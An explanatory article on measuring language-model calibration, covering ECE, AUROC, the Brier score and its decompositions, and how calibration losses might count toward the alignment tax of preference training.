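# The Brier score as a measure of language-model calibration, and its use in measuring the alignment tax

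## What does it mean for a language model to be well calibrated?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If it assigns 70% confidence to each of a few hundred answers, roughly 70% of them should be correct. Statisticians studied calibration for decades before researchers measured it in language models.

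Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 factual questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 30% confidence to the other 50, 15 of them right. Model B gives 95% confidence to every answer. The two would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but A is more useful to someone who has time to check only half the answers. That person could check A's 30% group and catch 35 of its 40 errors. B's confidence gives no reason to check one answer over another, and checking a random half would catch about 20 errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison with two models that are right 90% of the time, and concludes that the model whose confidence tracks its correctness is much more useful.

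A claim is a statement that is either true or false, whether a tester gives it to the model or the model makes it in an answer. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to a claim being true or to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% confidence are true.

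Confidence here is a number and doesn't imply a feeling of certainty. Testers can get it in different ways, such as from the probabilities the model computes for its next words or from its written statement that it is 80% sure. These numbers can differ for the same model, and one can be well calibrated while the other is not. Anyone who calls a model well calibrated therefore needs to say which kind of confidence they mean.

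### Why one answer is never enough

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, its answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. In the paper's example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the Danube flows through ten countries, which is true. We can't tell from this one case whether 0.7 was the right number, because a calibrated model assigns 0.7 to many true claims and a fair number of false ones. To find out, a tester has to collect many claims that the model rated at 0.7 and count how many are true.

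Calibration therefore depends on which questions are in the set. A model could be well calibrated on school science but badly overconfident on case law, and a pooled figure would not describe its calibration on either subject.

The match must also hold at each level of confidence, not just on average. If A's two confidence levels were swapped, 15 of the 50 answers at 90% would be right, and 45 of the 50 answers at 30% would be right. The model's average confidence and accuracy would both be 60%, but its confidences would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

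### Reading a reliability diagram

Researchers often first check calibration with a plot called a reliability diagram. To draw one, they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The horizontal axis shows the confidence in each bin, and the vertical axis shows the share of answers in that bin that are correct. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since the answers are right less often than the model's confidence implies, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

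Model A would have two points, both on the diagonal. Model B would have one point, at confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.60, well below the diagonal.

Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare two image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs. LeNet, an old network with 5 layers, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. ResNet, a newer one with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Although this result is nearly a decade old and concerns image classifiers, it shows that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated.

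Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. A point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. They place histograms of the confidences above their own diagrams to supply this information.

### Two summary numbers, and what each ignores

For comparing many models a single number is more convenient than a plot. The most common one is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

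ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. ECE weights each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence by the bin's share of all answers, and a lower ECE is better. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B's answers all fall in one bin, so its ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

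ECE doesn't measure whether a model's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. A model C that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidences are no more help than B's in deciding which answers to check. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

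ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin covering the whole range from 0 to 1, the wrong-way-round model above would score a perfect 0, but with ten bins it scores 0.60. Very narrow bins can make ECE too high. Each bin holds few answers, so its accuracy depends partly on chance, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, the chance differences don't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated model then gets a positive ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their binning.

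The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Model A scores 0.81. Models B and C score 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

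AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If we raise model A's 90% confidences to 99% and its 30% confidences to 80%, the resulting model D has the same AUROC because the order hasn't changed. But D now attaches 80% confidence to answers that are right 30% of the time.

| Model | Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on half the answers, 30% on the rest | 60% | 0 | 0.81 |
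| B | 95% on every answer | 60% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% on every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 99% on half the answers, 80% on the rest | 60% | 0.30 | 0.81 |

All four models have the same accuracy, and neither ECE nor AUROC alone identifies A as the best. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, increases with either kind of failure.

### How developers train a chat model

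A chat model has usually gone through several stages of training, and any of them can change its calibration.

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, so it continues a passage rather than replying to a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

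The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). This teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in the expected format.

Preference optimisation then trains the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for people, prefer. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits DPO with needing less computation and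 making training more stable.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check for correctness replaces the reward model. The language model receives a reward only when its answer passes the check, for example on a mathematics problem with a known solution.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Not every model follows this recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, and six of them went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. Researchers can compare versions saved after each stage to find which stage caused a change, but most comparisons include only the base model and the finished chat model. Some researchers use "instruction tuning" to mean SFT alone,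 while others use it for all training after the base model.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to be helpful and safe may make it worse at something else, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax, which nobody had yet measured, as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

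*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) is one of two papers that made the alignment tax measurable. It used a very mild form of alignment, a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and compared benchmark scores with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a word from a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. The paper cautions that heavier interventions might cause larger losses.

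OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. After RLHF, scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense completion, and on translation from French to English. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in reversed much of the decline, raising the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but leaving the others somewhat below. The paper describes such losses as a practical concern because people have an incentive to use the unaligned model if alignment makes a model less capable.

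In both papers, the tax meant a lower score on standard benchmarks. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this a performance tax, and separates it from the money that alignment work costs and the delay it adds before release. Its definition is broader than past usage because it covers any capability at which the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one, not just the ability to answer correctly. The tax is negative when training improves a score.

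Calibration was a stated goal from early on. Askell and colleagues wanted their assistant to be honest, and they wrote that an honest model should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, but they did not count lost calibration as part of the alignment tax. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that measuring the tax only by accuracy is too narrow and that it should include lost calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey, and name OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report as an exception.

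The omission matters because the definitions allow accuracy and calibration to change separately. Training that turned model A into model B would not reduce accuracy, so accuracy benchmarks would show an alignment tax of zero. But a person with time to check half the answers would catch about 20 errors instead of 35. Only measurement before and after training can show whether preference optimisation does something like this to real models, or whether they lose calibration and accuracy together.

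## What does the Brier score measure?

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's confidence in each claim and the truth. For n claims with confidences pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false,

BS = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Full confidence in every true claim and none in any false one scores 0, and the reverse scores 1.

A 70% confidence scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false, where lower is better. A 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way, so a model that gives 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. Moving from 50% to 70% lowers the score by 0.16 on a true claim and raises it by 0.24 on a false one, so it improves the average score only if more than 60% of such claims are true.

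The four models compared earlier, all with 60% accuracy, score 0.15 (A), 0.24 (C), 0.28 (D) and 0.36 (B). Model A has the best score. A single Brier score can't show whether a model's fault is exaggerated confidence, like D's, or a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, like C's. Statisticians can split the score into three terms that distinguish these faults.

### A score for weather forecasters

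Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters who knew how the Bureau would grade them could ignore the grading or start "playing the system" by forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this, and thought one was possible if forecasts were probabilities.

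The paper works through ten forecasts of rain, after three of which it rained. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone with no ability to tell wet periods from dry ones, who gave a 30% chance every time, would have scored 0.42, and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44. (These figures are on Brier's original scale, where they are twice as large as the formula above would give.)

The Bureau had already tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some people's criticism of it to misunderstanding or to disillusionment at how seldom forecasters could predict rain with much confidence. By 1988 it was one of the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), and the National Weather Service used a slightly modified version.

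### Different formulas under one name

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, or class:

P = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to class j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. This form ranges from 0 to 2. Full confidence in a wrong class adds 1 to the score for that class and 1 for the class that occurred. With two classes, such as rain and no rain, the two errors are the same size, so this form is twice the binary one.

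With more than two classes, the relation between the summed and binary forms is less simple. Suppose a model answers a four-option question with probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D. Its answer is A, with confidence 0.7. If A is correct, the summed form gives 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.14, while the binary form, which uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, gives 0.3² = 0.09.

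| Correct option | Summed over four options | Binary, on the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| C | 1.34 | 0.49 |
| D | 1.54 | 0.49 |

The summed form gives partial credit when the model's second choice turns out to be right, while the binary form doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining 0.3. But a tester who has only the model's confidence in its own answer can compute only the binary form.

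Papers on language models use both the summed and the binary form, usually calling either one the "Brier score". *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) uses the summed form for two open models answering medical exam questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the binary form to the confidence 15 models stated in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. A guess that puts 25% on each of four options scores 0.75 in the summed form and averages 0.1875 in the binary form.

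Mariya reports a score of 1.025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Arabic questions, which can't be a binary Brier score because those never exceed 1. Most results can't be matched to a scale this way. The same model's 0.806 on English questions is only slightly worse than guessing on its scale. The 0.367 that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would be far better on the same scale, but it is almost twice the guessing score on the scale they use.

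A third version, used in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), divides the summed form by the number of classes. In the example above with A correct, this version gives 0.035 and the binary form gives 0.09. But a uniform guess over four options scores 0.1875 in both, so readers can't tell from the guessing baseline which of the two a paper uses and have to check its formula.

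### Why an honest report has the best expected score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state Brier's aim precisely in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became a standard reference after its journal publication in 2007. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if any other report worsens their expected score.

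The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a claim has a chance q of being true and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the claim is true and the report costs (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is false and the report costs p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

where the last step adds and subtracts q². Nothing the forecaster reports can change q(1 − q). The rest, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the best report is q.

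A factual claim is already true or false, so we can read q, its chance of being true, as the share of true claims among all those the forecaster can't tell apart from it. A model that knew every answer could score 0 on factual questions, but even a perfect forecaster will usually score above 0 on questions about the future.

The formula also means a report that misses q by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever q is and whether the report is too high or too low, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Small errors therefore add little. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01, and an error of 0.3 adds 0.09.

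Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score were the absolute gap |p − y| instead of the squared one, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Accuracy also lacks the property, because it depends only on which outcome the forecaster considers more likely, so reports of 51% and 99% get the same score. Gneiting and Raftery class this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score but an exaggerated one does equally well.

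Given enough claims, a tester who uses a strictly proper score to compare two sets of confidences in the same claims won't prefer an exaggerated set to an honest one. Scoring alone doesn't make a model's confidences honest, but developers can use this property more directly by making the score a training reward.

### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a claim given probability p scores −ln p if it is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. Machine-learning papers usually call it negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the claims are independent, the total score depends only on the probability that the forecaster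 gave to the exact combination of outcomes that occurred.

The two scores differ most on confident errors.

| Confidence in a false claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a claim is false, raising the confidence in it from 99% to 99.99% increases the Brier penalty by 2% and doubles the logarithmic penalty. The Brier penalty for a single claim is at most 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

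Which behaviour is better depends on how people will use the confidences. Someone might act on a claim only if its probability exceeds a threshold c, which is higher when acting on a false claim would be more harmful. Gneiting and Raftery show that a proper score for yes-or-no claims amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%. The logarithmic score therefore suits uses where people act only when nearly certain, and where the difference between 99% and 99.99% would change what they do.

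That sensitivity also has a drawback. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that single data points can dominate the logarithmic score, which could cause serious trouble when some of the supposedly correct answers are wrong. In a set of 1,000 questions, one error in the answer key can change the average Brier score by at most 0.001, but it can make the average logarithmic score infinite. The problem is especially serious when models state their confidence in words or round numbers. The prompt used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues allows any figure from 0 to 100, and under the logarithmic score one wrong answer at 100 would outweigh all 199 other answers. A tester could cap confidences at, say, 99.9%, but the choice of cap would affect the results.

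### Very rare events

The Brier score is weakest when nearly all claims have the same outcome. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares constant forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event that happens 10% of the time. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, but Jewson calls it a disaster because it rules out an event that does happen. The logarithmic score reverses the order, since the 0% forecast gets an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. Jewson finds the same problem with an event that happens one time in a thousand, and concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

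The example is consistent with the proof, because an honest forecast of 10% would score 0.09 and beat both. Jewson objects to how the Brier score ranks two wrong forecasts. Only distance from the truth counts, so 0%, which is 10 points away, beats 25%, which is 15 points away. On exam-style questions that models get right 60% or 80% of the time, this fault seems tolerable, and not a good enough reason to give up a score that one wrong entry in the answer key can't ruin.

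The Brier score's insensitivity to small differences in confidence is a more serious fault for claims that are almost always true. If 99.9% of a model's routine factual statements are correct, an honest confidence of 99.9% scores 0.000999 on average, compared with 0.001 for claiming 100% and 0.00108 for claiming 99%. A tester would need a very large sample to tell these apart, but a person relying on the model might care a lot whether it errs once in a hundred times, once in a thousand or never. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measuring performance in image analysis, suggests considering the logarithmic score when missing a rare event should carry a heavy penalty.

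### The Brier skill score

Whether a Brier score of 0.2 is good depends on the questions. The Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast:

BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref

The usual reference is a constant forecast equal to the share of true claims, a. Each true claim scores (1 − a)² and each false one a², for an average of a(1 − a). A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the constant forecast, and a negative score is worse. For the four 60%-accurate models, the constant forecast scores 0.24, and the models' skill scores are 0.375 (A), 0 (C), −0.16 (D) and −0.51 (B).

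Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used the skill score to test five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so answering 40% every time gives a reference score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a reported skill score of 0.057. The other four models had skill scores between −0.41 and −0.80, which Nel attributes to overconfidence.

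Those negative scores are probably too harsh. A Brier score means little unless the confidence and the outcome refer to the same claim, and on many questions here they probably didn't. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2-XHigh gave a figure below 50% on only one question. If its figures were probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time, but Nel reports an accuracy of 65%. The model more likely answered "no" to many questions and gave its confidence in "no", which the scoring then treated as confidence in "yes".

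Raw Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable, because the reference score changes with the set. A forecast that always gives the share of true claims as its probability scores 0.25 if half the claims are true and 0.09 if 90% are. Hoessly shows how misleading such comparisons can be, using simulated patients whose true risks are known. For smoking, which applied to about 26% of patients, predictions that matched each patient's true probability had a median Brier score of 0.168. For osteoporosis, which affected 7%, predictions scored 0.064 even after Hoessly added an error of 0.1 to each.

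The skill score corrects for the share of true claims but not for how predictable each claim is. In another of Hoessly's simulations, outcomes split evenly and the true probabilities ranged uniformly from 0 to 1. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179. When the true probabilities lay closer to one half, predictions equal to the true probabilities scored 0.200. The reference score is 0.25 in both cases, so the flawed predictions get the higher skill score, 0.28 against 0.20. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of forecasting situations. They add that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

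Another difficulty arises when a tester scores a language model's confidence in its own answers. The share of true claims is then the model's accuracy, so two models can have different references on the same questions. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with 82.7% accuracy. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy. The references are 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer, which gives skill scores of about 0.28 and 0.50. The volunteer's confidence was a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

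## How much of a Brier score is calibration?

A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, although people often write that it does. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, for example, says that lower scores mean a model is well calibrated. Hoessly lists this belief among five common misconceptions about the score.

The blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) describes two perfectly calibrated forecasters with different Brier scores. One gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and has a Brier score of 0.25. The other gives either 0% or 100%, is always right, and scores 0.

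### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from the rest of the score. Sort a model's answers into groups that share the same confidence. Group k has confidence pₖ, holds a share wₖ of all the answers, and has accuracy qₖ. The model's overall accuracy is a. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ wₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

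resolution = Σₖ wₖ (qₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The reliability term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Its name is misleading because a higher value means worse calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model has a reliability term of 0.

The resolution term measures how widely the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. It is 0 if every group is equally accurate and reaches its maximum, a(1 − a), if the answers in each group are either all correct or all wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance the confidences would have if each were replaced by its group's accuracy.

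The uncertainty term is the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. It doesn't depend on the confidences, but it changes if training changes the accuracy.

The formula follows from the algebra used to show that the Brier score is proper. Answers with confidence pₖ and accuracy qₖ have an average score of (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The average of the first term over the groups is reliability. The average of the second is Σₖ wₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ), which equals a − Σₖ wₖ qₖ². The variance of qₖ is resolution, so Σₖ wₖ qₖ² equals a² plus resolution, and the second average is a(1 − a) minus resolution.

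Here are the terms for the four models from the earlier comparison, each of which gets 60% of its answers right.

| Model | Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on half the answers, 30% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| B | 95% on every answer | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| C | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
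| D | 99% on half the answers, 80% on the rest | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.279 |

Models A and C both have a perfect ECE, and the whole difference between their Brier scores is resolution.

A model can even have a lower Brier score and a worse reliability term than another, as D does compared with B. D's Brier score is better because its two confidence levels separate good answers from bad ones, which outweighs its slightly worse reliability. D is better calibrated by ECE, however, at 0.30 to B's 0.35. The two measures disagree because D's 80% group is right only 30% of the time, and the reliability term squares that 50-point gap, giving it more weight than ECE does.

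### What relabelling can repair

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more practical meaning. Suppose a tester replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. The reliability term is exactly how much this lowers the Brier score. The resolution term is how much lower the resulting score is than the constant forecast's.

Relabelling model D's 99% as 90% and its 80% as 30% turns it into model A and lowers its score from 0.279 to 0.15. Relabelling model B's 95% as 60% turns it into model C and lowers its score from 0.3625 to 0.24. Relabelling can't lower B's score any further, because B gives the same number to right and wrong answers. Improving on 0.24 would take a different source of confidence or more training.

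So if preference optimisation turned a model like A into one like D, developers could easily undo the damage, but if it turned A into B, they could undo only part of it.

One of Hoessly's simulations shows that the Brier score alone can't distinguish these two kinds of damage. The true probabilities ranged uniformly from 0 to 1. One set of predictions was always 0.1 too high, and another was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for the true probabilities. Subtracting 0.1 would correct nearly all of the predictions in the first set. The random errors in the second set do little harm to calibration over most of the range, since a prediction of 0.5, for example, covers equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. But recalibration can't separate those cases, because they have the same prediction.

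The reliability term is the most that relabelling could lower the Brier score, because it is calculated from the accuracies of the same answers being scored. In practice, a developer has to learn the new labels from one set of questions and apply them to another.

### Calibration's share of real scores

The share of a Brier score that comes from miscalibration varies widely, even for one model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on four sets of factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions per set, and the model stated its confidence in each answer. The last column below gives the reliability term divided by the Brier score.

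| Question set | Accuracy | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share from miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 28% |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 50% |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 65% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 90% |

The share rises as the questions get harder, because the model stayed confident on questions it mostly got wrong. The shares are approximate, since the three terms don't add up exactly to the Brier score. On NQ-open they sum to 0.433 instead of 0.416. Xi and colleagues attribute such mismatches to differences in confidence within their bins and say they range from 0.003 to 0.006, but several of the mismatches in their table are larger.

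They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. The probe scored 0.081 on TriviaQA and 0.076 on SimpleQA-Verified, the harder set, where the score was low almost entirely because nearly all the answers were wrong. The probe did better on TriviaQA, where its resolution was 0.116 and its reliability term only 0.001. On SimpleQA-Verified its resolution was 0.004 and its reliability term 0.019, so it did worse than a constant forecast, which would have scored 0.061.

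The Brier skill score is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so a model beats the constant forecast only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the constant forecast scored about 0.216. Four Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033, which is the amount by which their resolution exceeded their reliability term. Some of them had training data from after mid-2025, so recall may account for part of even this small gain. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the constant forecast by 0.018 because its reliability term was larger than its resolution.

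The terms can also explain why a model does better on one subject than another. dynomight tested GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold. GPT-4 had better Brier scores on politics than on science. Its calibration was much better on politics, but its ability to separate likely from unlikely events was only slightly better.

Judging confidences by ECE alone can lead to the wrong choice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence for small Qwen2.5 models: the confidence a model stated in words, a probe, and sampling agreement, which was based on how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. The table gives the results on the 842 test questions that had all three.

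| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After recalibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like model C. Sampling agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the resolution. The gain in resolution was about five times the loss in reliability. All the models came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the ranking might not hold for larger models.

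### What a published ECE says about the Brier score

Many papers report ECE but no Brier score. The two are linked by an inequality:

Brier score ≥ ECE²

This holds if both use the same confidences and outcomes, and the proof applies one fact twice. The average of some squared numbers is never less than the square of their average. Within a bin, the average of confidence minus outcome is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the bin's average squared error is at least that gap squared. Averaging over bins then gives

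Brier score ≥ Σₘ wₘ (confₘ − accₘ)² ≥ (Σₘ wₘ |confₘ − accₘ|)² = ECE²

where wₘ is the share of answers in bin m. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove a more general version that covers several other calibration measures.

A published ECE therefore gives a lower bound on the Brier score, but the bound is informative only when calibration is very bad. On SimpleQA-Verified, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661, so its Brier score had to be at least 0.437, and it was 0.532. On TriviaQA its ECE was 0.178, which gives a lower bound of 0.032, far below the actual 0.184. We can infer little about the Brier score from a low ECE, since a perfectly calibrated model can score anything from 0 to 0.25.

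The inequality is also a quick check for errors. If a paper reports an ECE of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.2 for the same answers, either one figure is wrong or the paper uses another version of the score. The inequality also holds for the version summed over all answer options, which is never lower than the binary version, but it can fail for the version divided by the number of options.

### How bins change the terms

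Murphy's formula assumes that a model uses a limited set of confidence values, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so most confidences occur only once. When all of them do, each group of answers with the same confidence contains one answer and has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, the reliability term then equals the whole Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term, so the split doesn't show how much of the score is due to miscalibration.

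Testers therefore usually sort the confidences into bins and use each bin's average confidence as pₖ. The reliability term then depends on the choice of bins. Splitting a bin in two can raise the term but never lower it. With a single bin, the term measures only the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, and with one bin per answer, it equals the entire Brier score.

ECE depends on the bins too, so the probe that Ghosh and colleagues tested looked about as well calibrated as stated confidence with 10 bins but clearly worse with 15.

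Binning also breaks the formula, because it ignores differences in confidence within a bin. If a tester put all of model A's answers in one bin, reliability and resolution would both be 0, and the three terms would add up to 0.24 instead of 0.15. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the missing pieces:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

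WBV is the average variance of the confidences within each bin. WBC is twice the average covariance between confidence and outcome within each bin, so it is large when the more confident answers in a bin are more often right. For model A in one bin, WBV is 0.09 and WBC is 0.18, which brings the sum back to 0.15.

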